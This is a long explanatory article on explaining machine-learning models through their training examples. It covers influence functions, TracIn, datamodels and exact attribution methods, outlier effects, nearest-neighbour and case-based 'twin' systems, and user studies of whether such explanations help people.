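# Explaining AI Models Through Their Training Examples, and Whether It Helps Users

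## What it means to explain a model by its training examples

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's behaviour by showing a person some of the data the model learned from. If a program labels a photograph of a mole as malignant, the doctor might see five photographs of moles from the program's training data, each with its diagnosis. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of such methods, attributes their appeal to psychology, since people commonly explain and argue by citing cases. But showing examples beside an output does not explain how the two are connected, and understanding the possible connections requires some background on how a model learns.

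### How a model learns from examples

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a program to sort photographs into dogs and fish. They used 900 training images of each animal, and the program labelled 591 of 600 new images correctly. Each training example was a photograph with its correct label. The program computes its output from a photograph's pixels and a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts.

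The adjustment needs a measure of error. The loss on one example is a number that stays near zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples small:

minimise (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

where L(z₁, θ) is the loss on the first example, and so on. The search goes in small steps. For each parameter, the training procedure calculates how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient. The procedure then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times with other examples. Because every output depends on the same parameters, a step that lowers the loss on one photograph also shifts the loss on others. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Instance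 explanations*, a university lecture, present this spillover as one way to measure how much a training example matters to an output.

Koh and Liang took Inception v3, an image network that was already trained, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. The other layers, which they kept frozen, turn each photograph into a list of numbers called its embedding. Photographs with similar features get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how similar the photographs are. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of "fish".

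In a model this simple, a gradient step on one photograph moves the weights along that photograph's embedding, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. A misclassified photograph therefore moves the weights much more than one the model already classifies correctly with confidence, which hardly moves them at all.

### Three claims about one example

Suppose the program labels a new photograph as a fish, and the screen shows a training image with the caption "because of this". The caption could mean any of the following:

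- **The example changed the model.** If the training image had been missing, training would have ended with different parameters, and the probability of "fish" would now be different. The size of that difference is the example's influence. Methods that estimate it go by the name of training data attribution.
- **The example resembles the input.** Its embedding lies close to the embedding of the new photograph. The training examples that lie closest are the input's nearest neighbours.
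- **The example took part in the decision.** The program compared the new photograph with the stored training image, and the result of that comparison went into the output.

No training image takes part in computing the dog-and-fish classifier's outputs. Once training ends, the program uses only its parameters, and deleting all 1,800 images would not change any output. Any example shown beside an output is therefore a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure looked up after the decision. Examples can take part only in case-based models, which compute an output by comparing the input with stored examples or prototypes. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) describes a mixed design in which the nearest neighbours determine a fixed share of the output, and notes that this still does not reveal the neighbours' influence. Measuring that influence would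 require removing them and retraining the model.

Training examples can also strongly influence a prediction without resembling the input. For a fish photograph that the Inception classifier labelled correctly, Koh and Liang found that some of the most helpful training images were dogs whose embeddings were far from that of the fish. Training fits one set of weights to all the images together, so a dog picture can alter the weight on a feature that matters for a fish. This depends on the model. When Koh and Liang trained an older kind of classifier on the same photographs, influence faded with distance in pixels, nearby fish mostly helped and dogs mostly harmed. For that classifier, showing the nearest neighbours would have been a fair substitute for showing the influential images.

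In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) compared each input's most influential training examples with its nearest neighbours, using lists of one to twenty examples. For a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, the two lists shared between 0.67% and 1.24% of their members. The overlap was low partly because a few unusual images took up many places in the influence lists. Giving less weight to examples that affect the whole model raised the overlap, but only to between 2.6% and 5.6%. In a much simpler model of handwritten digits, the same correction brought it to between 26% and 35%.

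Language models show a similar split. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested twelve attribution methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Ranking training documents by gradient-based estimates of influence gave results that had negligible correlation with ranking them by embedding similarity. For pairs of documents, one kind of score predicted which document the other would rank higher somewhat better than chance, but in no more than about 65% of cases. Part of the mismatch is disagreement between estimates of the same thing, since some gradient-based methods also ranked the full data very differently from one another. Even so, it would be unwise to show someone a similar document and call it the cause of an output.

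Knowing where the training data came from is not enough to explain a model's output. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular-data models trained on generated data, with a record of how each training task arose. It found that a plausible link between an output and a data source was not the same as an effect that shows up when the model is retrained.

Explaining a prediction with similar training examples has its own difficulty, because someone has to choose how to measure similarity. Poché and colleagues explain that distance between raw inputs mostly describes the data, while distance between embeddings at least takes the model into account. But a person who sees two "similar" images still has to guess what makes them similar. If both objects are red and round, the person may assume the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

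### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the label on one photograph, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Training examples can serve as either. A training image's influence on the loss for a single fish photograph is local information, and its influence on accuracy across all test photographs is global. Nearest neighbours are always local because they are found for a particular input. Prototypes, which are examples chosen to represent a class or a region of the data, usually serve as global explanations. For instance, a dozen fish and a dozen dogs could together cover what the training set contains. In a model that classifies by comparing inputs with prototypes, the prototype closest to an input is also a local explanation.

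A set of representative examples may not describe the model at all. Nematov (2024) points out in *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* that existing methods often pick prototypes using only the data and the correct labels. Two classifiers with the same training set would then get identical prototypes, even if one relied on fins and the other on blue water. Such prototypes summarise the data, and it would take further evidence to show that they also describe what a model learned.

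Most other explanations highlight features of the input. A heat map laid over the fish photograph might mark the stripes as the region that mattered most. Covert and Lee compare the two approaches using a table of data, where feature-based methods test what happens without a column and example-based methods test what happens without a row. For Koh and Liang, highlighting explains how a finished model gets from an input to an output, while influence explains where the model came from. A heat map can point to the stripes but doesn't show that the training data contained many clownfish. Five clownfish from the training data show that, but the viewer still has to work out that the stripes matter.

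### What counts as understanding

An explanation is supposed to help people understand a model. "Understanding" is vague, so we can define it here as three testable abilities: predicting what the model will do, telling its correct outputs from its wrong ones, and finding its faults.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measures explanations by how much they improve people's predictions of a model's output. In a forward simulation test, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. The predictor answers once without the explanation and once with it, and the explanation is useful if the second answers are better.

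People can do well on this test without knowing anything about the model. Anyone who can tell a fish from a dog would correctly predict the Koh and Liang classifier's output 98.5% of the time just by naming the animal. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced correct and incorrect model outputs in their tests.

Judging single outputs is a separate skill. The person has to accept the model's correct labels and reject its wrong ones without knowing which are which. An explanation that makes people accept every label raises their score on the correct ones but also produces overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. Finding faults is mostly a developer's task. The developer looks for problems such as mislabelled training images or a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, like blue water behind the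 fish.

An explanation that helps users with one task may not help them with another. In simulation experiments, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that accurate explanations worked best for spotting features a model should not use, robust ones for counterfactual prediction, and short ones for forward prediction under time pressure. Whether training examples help users therefore probably depends on the task.

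Many studies rely only on questionnaires, which measure whether people feel informed, trust the model or like the explanation. None of these is the same as having the three abilities. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for instance, reports that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. Both are self-reports, and a reader who feels confident may still predict the model badly.

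Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that an explanation can satisfy people without improving their performance. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age to start drawing a US state pension. After each answer, one group got an explanation with information about the solution, another got an empty explanation, and a third got none. People given empty explanations were as satisfied as those given informative ones, but on the later test they made larger errors than the informed group and did no better than people given no explanation. These explanations were sentences, not training examples, but the same problem could affect any study that relies on ratings. Hase and Bansal likewise found that users' ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

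### Faithful and useless, persuasive and false

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. When the explanation is a training example, its faithfulness depends on the caption. Captioning a nearest neighbour "the image that led to this output" may be false even when "the most similar image in the training data" would be accurate.

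A training example can influence a model's output and still not help the user who asked about that output. One of Koh and Liang's training photographs contained both a dog and a fish, and the model was less sure of it than of any other. When they changed that one image invisibly and retrained the model, 16 of 30 test photographs of a particular dog changed label. But a user who asks about one of those test photographs and sees the dog-and-fish photograph learns almost nothing about the dog, and a user who asks about the next one may see the same photograph again. In Barshan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the five most influential images for each of 10,000 inputs came from a pool of only 4,869. Their surname classifier correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian, but the names with the most influence on that output were Russian ones, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, that the model had misclassified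 as Japanese. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with dogs and fish in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, and add that such images do help someone who is debugging the model.

The opposite failure, a convincing explanation that misrepresents how a model reached its output, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the convincing explanation beside it shows how the program reached that prediction. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, whose fluent explanations can hide that an output rests on a spurious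 correlation.

Choosing explanation methods by their popularity with users could make this worse. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which follow the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Losing a little accuracy is unavoidable, since people need explanations simplified. But if researchers keep whichever methods users prefer, they may reward explanations that match what users already believed, even when those beliefs are wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right.

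A false explanation can still improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight was false. The same could happen with training examples if a system showed randomly chosen crisp photographs beside confident outputs and randomly chosen blurry ones beside doubtful outputs. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.Иor does showing that removing an example changes the output prove that anyone benefits from seeing it, so faithfulness and usefulness need separate experiments.

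Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. An attribution method scores every item in the training data, but *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) treats sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples as small enough for a person to read. Even if every score were exact, an explanation of that size would leave out most of the scored examples.

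## Finding the examples that changed the model

The direct way to learn whether a training example changed a model is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Most attribution methods estimate the result of this test without retraining.

### Removing an example and retraining

Take three training examples, written as (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The model is a straight line through the origin, y = θx, so its only parameter is the slope θ. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors:

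θ = (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23/14 ≈ 1.64

At x = 2.2 the model predicts 2.2 × 23/14 ≈ 3.61.

Without (3, 6), the other two points lie exactly on the line y = x, so the slope falls to 1 and the prediction to 2.20. Without (2, 2), the training point nearest to 2.2, the slope rises to 1.9 and the prediction to 4.18. So the most influential point, (3, 6), is not the most similar one. Including (2, 2) lowers the prediction from 4.18 to 3.61, so a caption that credited that point with the prediction would mislead.

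Retraining a neural network takes much longer than refitting a line. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a highly optimised program that trained a small image classifier on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in 17 seconds, on one data-centre graphics chip. Even at that speed, retraining once for each of the 50,000 images would occupy the chip for almost ten days. ImageNet, another photograph collection, has 1.2 million training images and needs much bigger models.

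Retraining is also noisy. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one image. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found a related problem on ImageNet in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Two more passes through the full data lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679, which could hide the effect of removing a single image.

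### Estimating the change without retraining

Koh and Liang brought the influence function, a shortcut from statistics, into modern machine learning. The method estimates how the model's parameters would shift if one training example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing that example entirely.

Call the average training loss R(θ), and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give the loss on one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

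R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Every example already has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n deletes z. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero:

∇R(θ_new) + ε · ∇L(z, θ_new) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. Nobody knows θ_new without retraining, but if ε is tiny it lies close to θ̂, and over a short distance the gradient changes almost linearly. With Δ for the change in the parameters, this gives

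∇R(θ_new) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + H · Δ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. It records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero, because θ̂ was the old minimum. If we also treat the gradient on z as constant over such a short move, what remains is H · Δ + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0. Solving for Δ and setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated effect of removal:

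Δ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

To get from parameters to one output, multiply by the gradient of the loss on the test example, z_test:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The superscript T means we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products. A positive result means removing z would raise the loss on the test example, so z helped.

The gradient on z measures how strongly z pulls on the finished model's parameters. At the minimum, the pulls from all the training examples cancel. If z is removed, the other examples move the parameters to a new balance, and the inverse Hessian converts the missing pull into the size and direction of that move. The same pull produces a small move where the other examples constrain the parameters tightly, and a large one where those examples vary little and so constrain the parameters weakly. The gradient on the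 test example then measures how much the move affects the output in question.

Leaving out the Hessian gives misleading results even in simple models. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula rated every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With it, many of the examples rated harmful were 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image.

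If the loss for the three-point line is half the squared error, the gradient on (3, 6) is 3 × (4.93 − 6) ≈ −3.21, and the second derivatives of the three losses add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The factor 1/n cancels because H is an average. The estimated change in the slope is −3.21/14 ≈ −0.23, which gives a prediction of 3.11.

| Point removed | Prediction at x = 2.2 after refitting | Influence estimate |
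|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| (1, 1) | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| (2, 2) | 4.18 | 4.02 |
| (3, 6) | 2.20 | 3.11 |

The estimates put the three points in the right order but miss almost two thirds of the effect of (3, 6), because the Hessian still includes the point we are trying to remove. That point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so only 5 remain without it, and −3.21/5 ≈ −0.64 gives the correct slope of exactly 1. Statisticians call (3, 6) a high-leverage point because it is so far out that it largely determines the line by itself. In a big dataset, most examples have little leverage and the error hardly matters. It matters most for unusual examples, which tend to rank near the top by influence.

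A bigger practical obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, which is too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by using approximate solvers that only need to multiply the Hessian by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They use these solvers to compute H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each test example. After that, each training example requires only its gradient and a dot product with the result.

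On a simple classifier for the digits 0 to 9, trained on 55,000 images, these estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 most influential images. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This result was encouraging because the derivation does not strictly apply to neural networks. It assumes that the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions, so practitioners add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, a step called damping.

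### Following the training run

Another approach is to look at what happened during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called TracIn. In its ideal form, TracIn measures how much the loss on a test example falls at each training step that uses example z, and the sum of these falls is the influence of z. If every step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in the test loss over the course of training.

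That version requires choosing the test example before training begins. It also breaks down when a step uses a batch of examples, because there is no obvious way to divide the change among them. A gradient approximation deals with both problems. A step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, so the loss on the test example falls by about

η · ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z_test, θ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on z also lowers the test loss. In a small digit classifier, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change in loss at each step. Storing every step is impractical, so the usable version adds up the product of the gradients over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers routinely save during training.

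TracIn needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has converged, but its scores depend on which checkpoints are used. In the three-point line example, if training starts at θ = 0, all three points initially pull the slope upwards, with strengths 1, 4 and 18. At the final slope, (3, 6) still pulls up, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) pull down. The score for (2, 2) would therefore show it raising the prediction at an early checkpoint and lowering it at a late one.

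Garima and colleagues saw something similar in a CIFAR-10 network trained with some deliberately wrong labels. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs using scores from the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks using scores from the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. In their digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did, since gradients shrink once the loss flattens. The overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

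Checkpoints have one advantage over tracing every step, which is that they give two identical training examples the same score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that step-by-step tracing will almost certainly give them different scores, just because training used them at different moments.

TracIn also differs from removal in what it measures. If the training data contain ten near-copies of one photograph, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other nine have the same effect on the model. TracIn instead scores each copy by its contribution during training. Garima and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer their method, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn where a model's behaviour came from. But a high TracIn score doesn't show that the output would have been different without the example.

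### Learning the effect from many retrainings

Ilyas and colleagues took the opposite route and did the retraining on an enormous scale. They trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images, and recorded how each network did on a given test image. (Their measure was the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one.) Then they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from a list of which training images were present:

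margin ≈ b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is 1 if the first training image was in the random half and 0 if it was not, and the other images are coded the same way. The formula does not use what the images look like. The weight w₁ is the estimated effect of including the first image. The fitting procedure pushes most weights towards zero, on the assumption that any one prediction depends on a limited number of images. The fitted formula is called a datamodel. For the three-point line, one row of the fitting data would be 1, 1, 0 with the outcome 2.20, and another would be 1, 0, 1 with the outcome 4.18.

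Datamodels are surprisingly accurate, given that neural network training doesn't simply add up fixed contributions. On new random halves of the data, the correlation between their predictions and the actual average outputs was above 0.99. They also predicted the effect of removing chosen images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, was enough to make models get that test image wrong. Mislabeling 35 chosen training images had the same effect.

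The training images with the largest positive weights tended to look like the test image and come from the same class. This gives some support to showing similar examples, since the most influential images can also be similar ones.

A datamodel describes the average result of training on these data, so it is limited as an explanation of the particular model a user has. Datamodels also take a lot of computation, although the same 300,000 networks can be used for every test image. *TRAK* (2023) aims to make the same kind of prediction with much less computation. It treats the trained network as if it were linear in its parameters, computes a gradient for each example, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages the results over a small number of trained models. Its developers applied it to ImageNet classifiers and to language models, for which datamodels were hardly practical.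 How well it works depends on how good the linear approximation is.

### How accurate the estimates are

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) lays out the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example by dropping a random 1% each time.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
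3. Predict each of those outputs by adding up the method's scores for the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Because only the order counts, a method can score high and still be far off on the size of the effects. For example, if we scored the influence estimates for removing each of the three points in the line example, they would get a 1, even though they miss most of the effect of removing (3, 6). The test also uses random groups of examples, while a user sees only a few from the top of the list, so a good score does not guarantee that those few are right.

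Before this score became standard, researchers mostly tested estimates by removing single examples and comparing the results with the estimates. Basu and colleagues did this across many networks and found that the early successes did not carry over to larger ones. For the test digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper image network. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test photographs they tried.

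The correlation also depended on training settings and network width. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, it was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network of this kind from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Even in the small digit network where Koh and Liang had reported success, the estimates were good only for the most influential training images and got much worse further down the ranking.

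Why this happens is less settled. Basu and colleagues point to the sharper curvature of deep networks, which makes a straight-line extrapolation fail sooner. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and validation procedures and considered the proposed reason still unclear.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer the most interesting reply. They argue that the estimates are fairly accurate, but for a different question. They split the gap between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

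- **Starting point.** Retraining starts again from the original initial parameters, while the influence function describes small moves away from the finished model. A deep network has many good solutions, and the two routes can end in different ones.
- **Damping.** The constant added to the Hessian acts like a penalty on moving far from the original parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Part of the change after further training then comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
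- **Straight-line extrapolation.** The true effect of removal may curve.
- **Approximate solving.** The shortcuts for the inverse Hessian introduce errors of their own.

The last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and they were small across the networks tested. The first three made up most of the gap, and they come from comparing the estimate with the wrong target. Bae and colleagues therefore define a better target, which they reach by raising the finished model's loss on example z while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. The result is roughly the model you get by making it forget z while changing as little else as possible.

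Influence estimates match this target well. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers, their rank correlation was 0.01 with retraining from scratch and 0.99 with the new target. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.76. Each comparison used only 20 removed examples, so the exact numbers are rough, but the pattern held across the networks tested.

Basu and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they retrained from scratch or from the finished model, whereas Bae and colleagues found that this choice was one of the main sources of the gap. The two groups used different networks and settings, which may fully explain the disagreement.

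Bae and colleagues say that the new target is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and that seems right if the goal is to decide which examples a person should inspect. It is less useful for explaining an answer to a user. "Without this photograph, the model would have given a different answer" is a claim about retraining, and influence estimates of this kind don't support it in deep networks. They instead estimate what would happen if someone edited the finished model to forget the photograph while keeping its other predictions unchanged. This is harder to put in a caption, and probably few users would want to know it.

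*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) answers the retraining question much better than earlier methods by computing the influence function exactly. It treats the weight of each training example as an adjustable number, so that training becomes one long calculation from these weights to the final output. A program then works backwards through the calculation, adding up at each step how slightly changing each example's weight would have changed the output. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one output.

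They also fix all the randomness, so that the retrained model has the same initial parameters and sees the data in the same order as the original. The question is then about this particular model. On CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the images removed, *MAGIC* scored 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best earlier methods, one of which was TRAK. (The comparison is a bit hard on the earlier methods, which aim at the average over many runs and cannot predict the quirks of one.)

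The newest figures are slightly lower for images. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, averaged over ten differently seeded networks on CIFAR-10 and got 0.91 for exact influence scores with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. The drop is what one would expect, because even an exact influence function is a straight-line prediction and gets worse as the change to the data grows. For a 92-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, the scores were above 0.99. (Scaling to the full training data of a large language model is a separate problem.)

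Researchers can now predict the effect of removing training data with high accuracy, at least for modest models and small removals. This requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that a small change in the weights on the training examples doesn't cause wild changes in how the model responds. Many standard procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the first few hundred training steps as a fixed starting point is often enough to fix this, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

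Exact scores also take a lot of computation. Each output requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model did. For a small CIFAR-10 network that is about 15 minutes, far less than TRAK needs to explain a single output. But TRAK's total computation stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows, while exact scores require another pass for each one. Chen and colleagues try to reduce the number of passes by running each one on a weighted mixture of many outputs. For 500 test images, their best method scored 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100. These scores beat the alternatives at the same number of passes, but they are far below the 0.91 that 500 passes give. Near-exact scores are therefore probably practical for a developer investigating one important failure, but a product that shows training examples beside every output would have to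 use the faster estimates, which are still weak.

### Why outliers come out on top, and what correcting for them costs

Even with better estimates, the most influential examples would often be bad explanations. A photograph that is mislabelled, or that looks like nothing else in its class, still has a high loss and a large gradient at the end of training. Removing it shifts the parameters so far that many outputs change, including ones unrelated to the photograph.

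Barshan and colleagues illustrate this with a small two-class problem in which a single outlier is the most influential example for every input in a large region. For each remaining input, the most influential example is one of five other high-loss examples. Their CIFAR-10 network gave an average probability of only 0.511 to the labels of the five most influential examples for each input.

Their correction, RelatIF, changes the question. Ordinary influence asks which example would change this output most if it were removed. RelatIF asks which example would change this output most for a given small amount of change to the model as a whole. The answer is a simple division:

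relative influence = influence on this output / size of the shift in all the parameters

An outlier's score falls because its influence on the output, though large, is smaller than its effect on everything else, while examples that mainly affect this output move up. The score now depends only on the direction of the parameter shift, not its length. A second version divides the influence by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss, which limits the change in the model's predictions instead of the change in its parameters.

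The lists improve a lot, so users would see more typical and more specific examples. In the two-class illustration, 65 examples now share the space outside the outlier's region, instead of five. In the CIFAR-10 network, the top-five lists for 10,000 inputs drew on about 26,400 different training images, up from 4,869, and the average probability of their labels rose from 0.511 to 0.928.

With RelatIF, the top-ranked example is no longer the one whose removal would change the output most. Barshan and colleagues tested the effect of removal on a digit classifier. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top-ranked training example and retrained the model. Removing the examples picked by ordinary influence changed the model's losses across the training set about ten times as much as removing RelatIF's picks. RelatIF is designed to work this way, but "this example shaped the model" would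 be a much weaker claim about its picks. The three-point line is an extreme case. The model has only one parameter, so every removal changes that same parameter. Once the size of the change is divided out, all three points get the same score, even though (3, 6) had the decisive role.

Another way to keep outliers from ranking too high is to measure uncertainty instead of loss. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much the entropy of the prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty, would rise without them. An ordinary network gives an output but no measure of how certain the data make it, so the method approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides this measure and is built from the network's gradients.

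The stand-in's uncertainty depends on the training inputs, not their labels, so a wrong label cannot push an example up the list. For single examples, the score is close to RelatIF's, which Tailor and colleagues use to explain why RelatIF picks fewer outliers. When choosing several examples to show together, ordinary influence adds up individual scores and may fill the list with near-copies of one photograph. With their method, a second copy adds little because the first has already removed most of the uncertainty that the second could remove, so the list is more varied. They report competitive results in tests that include removing the top-ranked examples and retraining.

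The score has no sign, though, so it does not show whether an example supported the output or counted against it. It can also be high for an example that did not change the prediction. On the three-point line, the certainty of the slope depends on the sum of the squared x values. Removing the point at x = 3 cuts that sum from 14 to 5, more than removing either of the others would. This is still true if the point's label is 3 instead of 6, but all three points then lie on the line y = x, and removing any one of them changes no predictions.

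## Whether similar examples take part in the decision

A case-based model uses the similar examples shown beside its output to decide that output. In post-hoc retrieval, a separate search finds the examples afterwards. Both can show the same images, so users cannot tell from the examples alone which kind of system they have.

A one-nearest-neighbour model stores the three points from the previous section, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and outputs the y value of the one whose x is closest to the input. At x = 2.2 it outputs 2, because (2, 2) is the closest point. The fitted line outputs 3.61, and (2, 2) affects that number only because it helped determine the slope.

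| Point removed | Fitted line at x = 2.2 | One-nearest-neighbour model at x = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3.72 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4.18 | 6 |
| (3, 6) | 2.20 | 2 |

For the nearest-neighbour model, "because of this example" is literally true of (2, 2). Removing that point changes the output to 6, while removing either of the others has no effect. The line depends on all three points, but after training it needs only its slope, whereas the nearest-neighbour model still needs its stored points to produce any output.

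*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) defines example attribution as a set of weights on the training examples. The prediction is the sum of the training labels, each multiplied by its weight. For the nearest-neighbour model at x = 2.2, the weights are 0, 1 and 0. The line also has such weights, about 0.16, 0.31 and 0.47, because its slope is a weighted sum of the y values. So having such weights does not prove that a program looked up any training examples.

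### Fetching examples after the decision

Post-hoc retrieval is simple to build. The developer runs every training example through the trained network and saves the embeddings. When a new input arrives, the network computes its output as usual, and a second program lists the training examples whose embeddings are closest to the new input's. OLMoTrace, a tool that finds training documents sharing exact phrases with a language model's answer, also searches after the model has produced its output.

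A more careful version of this idea comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving similar solved ones. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) use the term "twin system" for a neural network and a case-based reasoner that run side by side on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the reasoner explains it. If the network predicts the price of a house, the reasoner finds houses with similar features and shows what they sold for.

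The twin's search has to use the network's weighting of the features, or it would describe only the housing data. One way to get this weighting is to set a feature to zero in every training example and average how much the network's predictions change. If setting house size to zero changes the predicted price a lot and setting the number of rooms to zero hardly changes it, the search will treat two houses of similar size as close even when their room counts differ.

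A single set of weights for the whole dataset is crude, because location might matter a lot for a flat but little for a farm. Keane and Kenny report that weights tailored to each query did much better in tests by a South Korean group. However, the group had trained that method to produce weights instead of predictions, so there were no network predictions for it to explain.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) extends twinning to image networks. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) explains that one such system, COLE-HP, multiplies each number in the embedding by its weight in the network's last layer. Each product is one feature's contribution to the class score, and the search compares these contributions instead of the raw embeddings.

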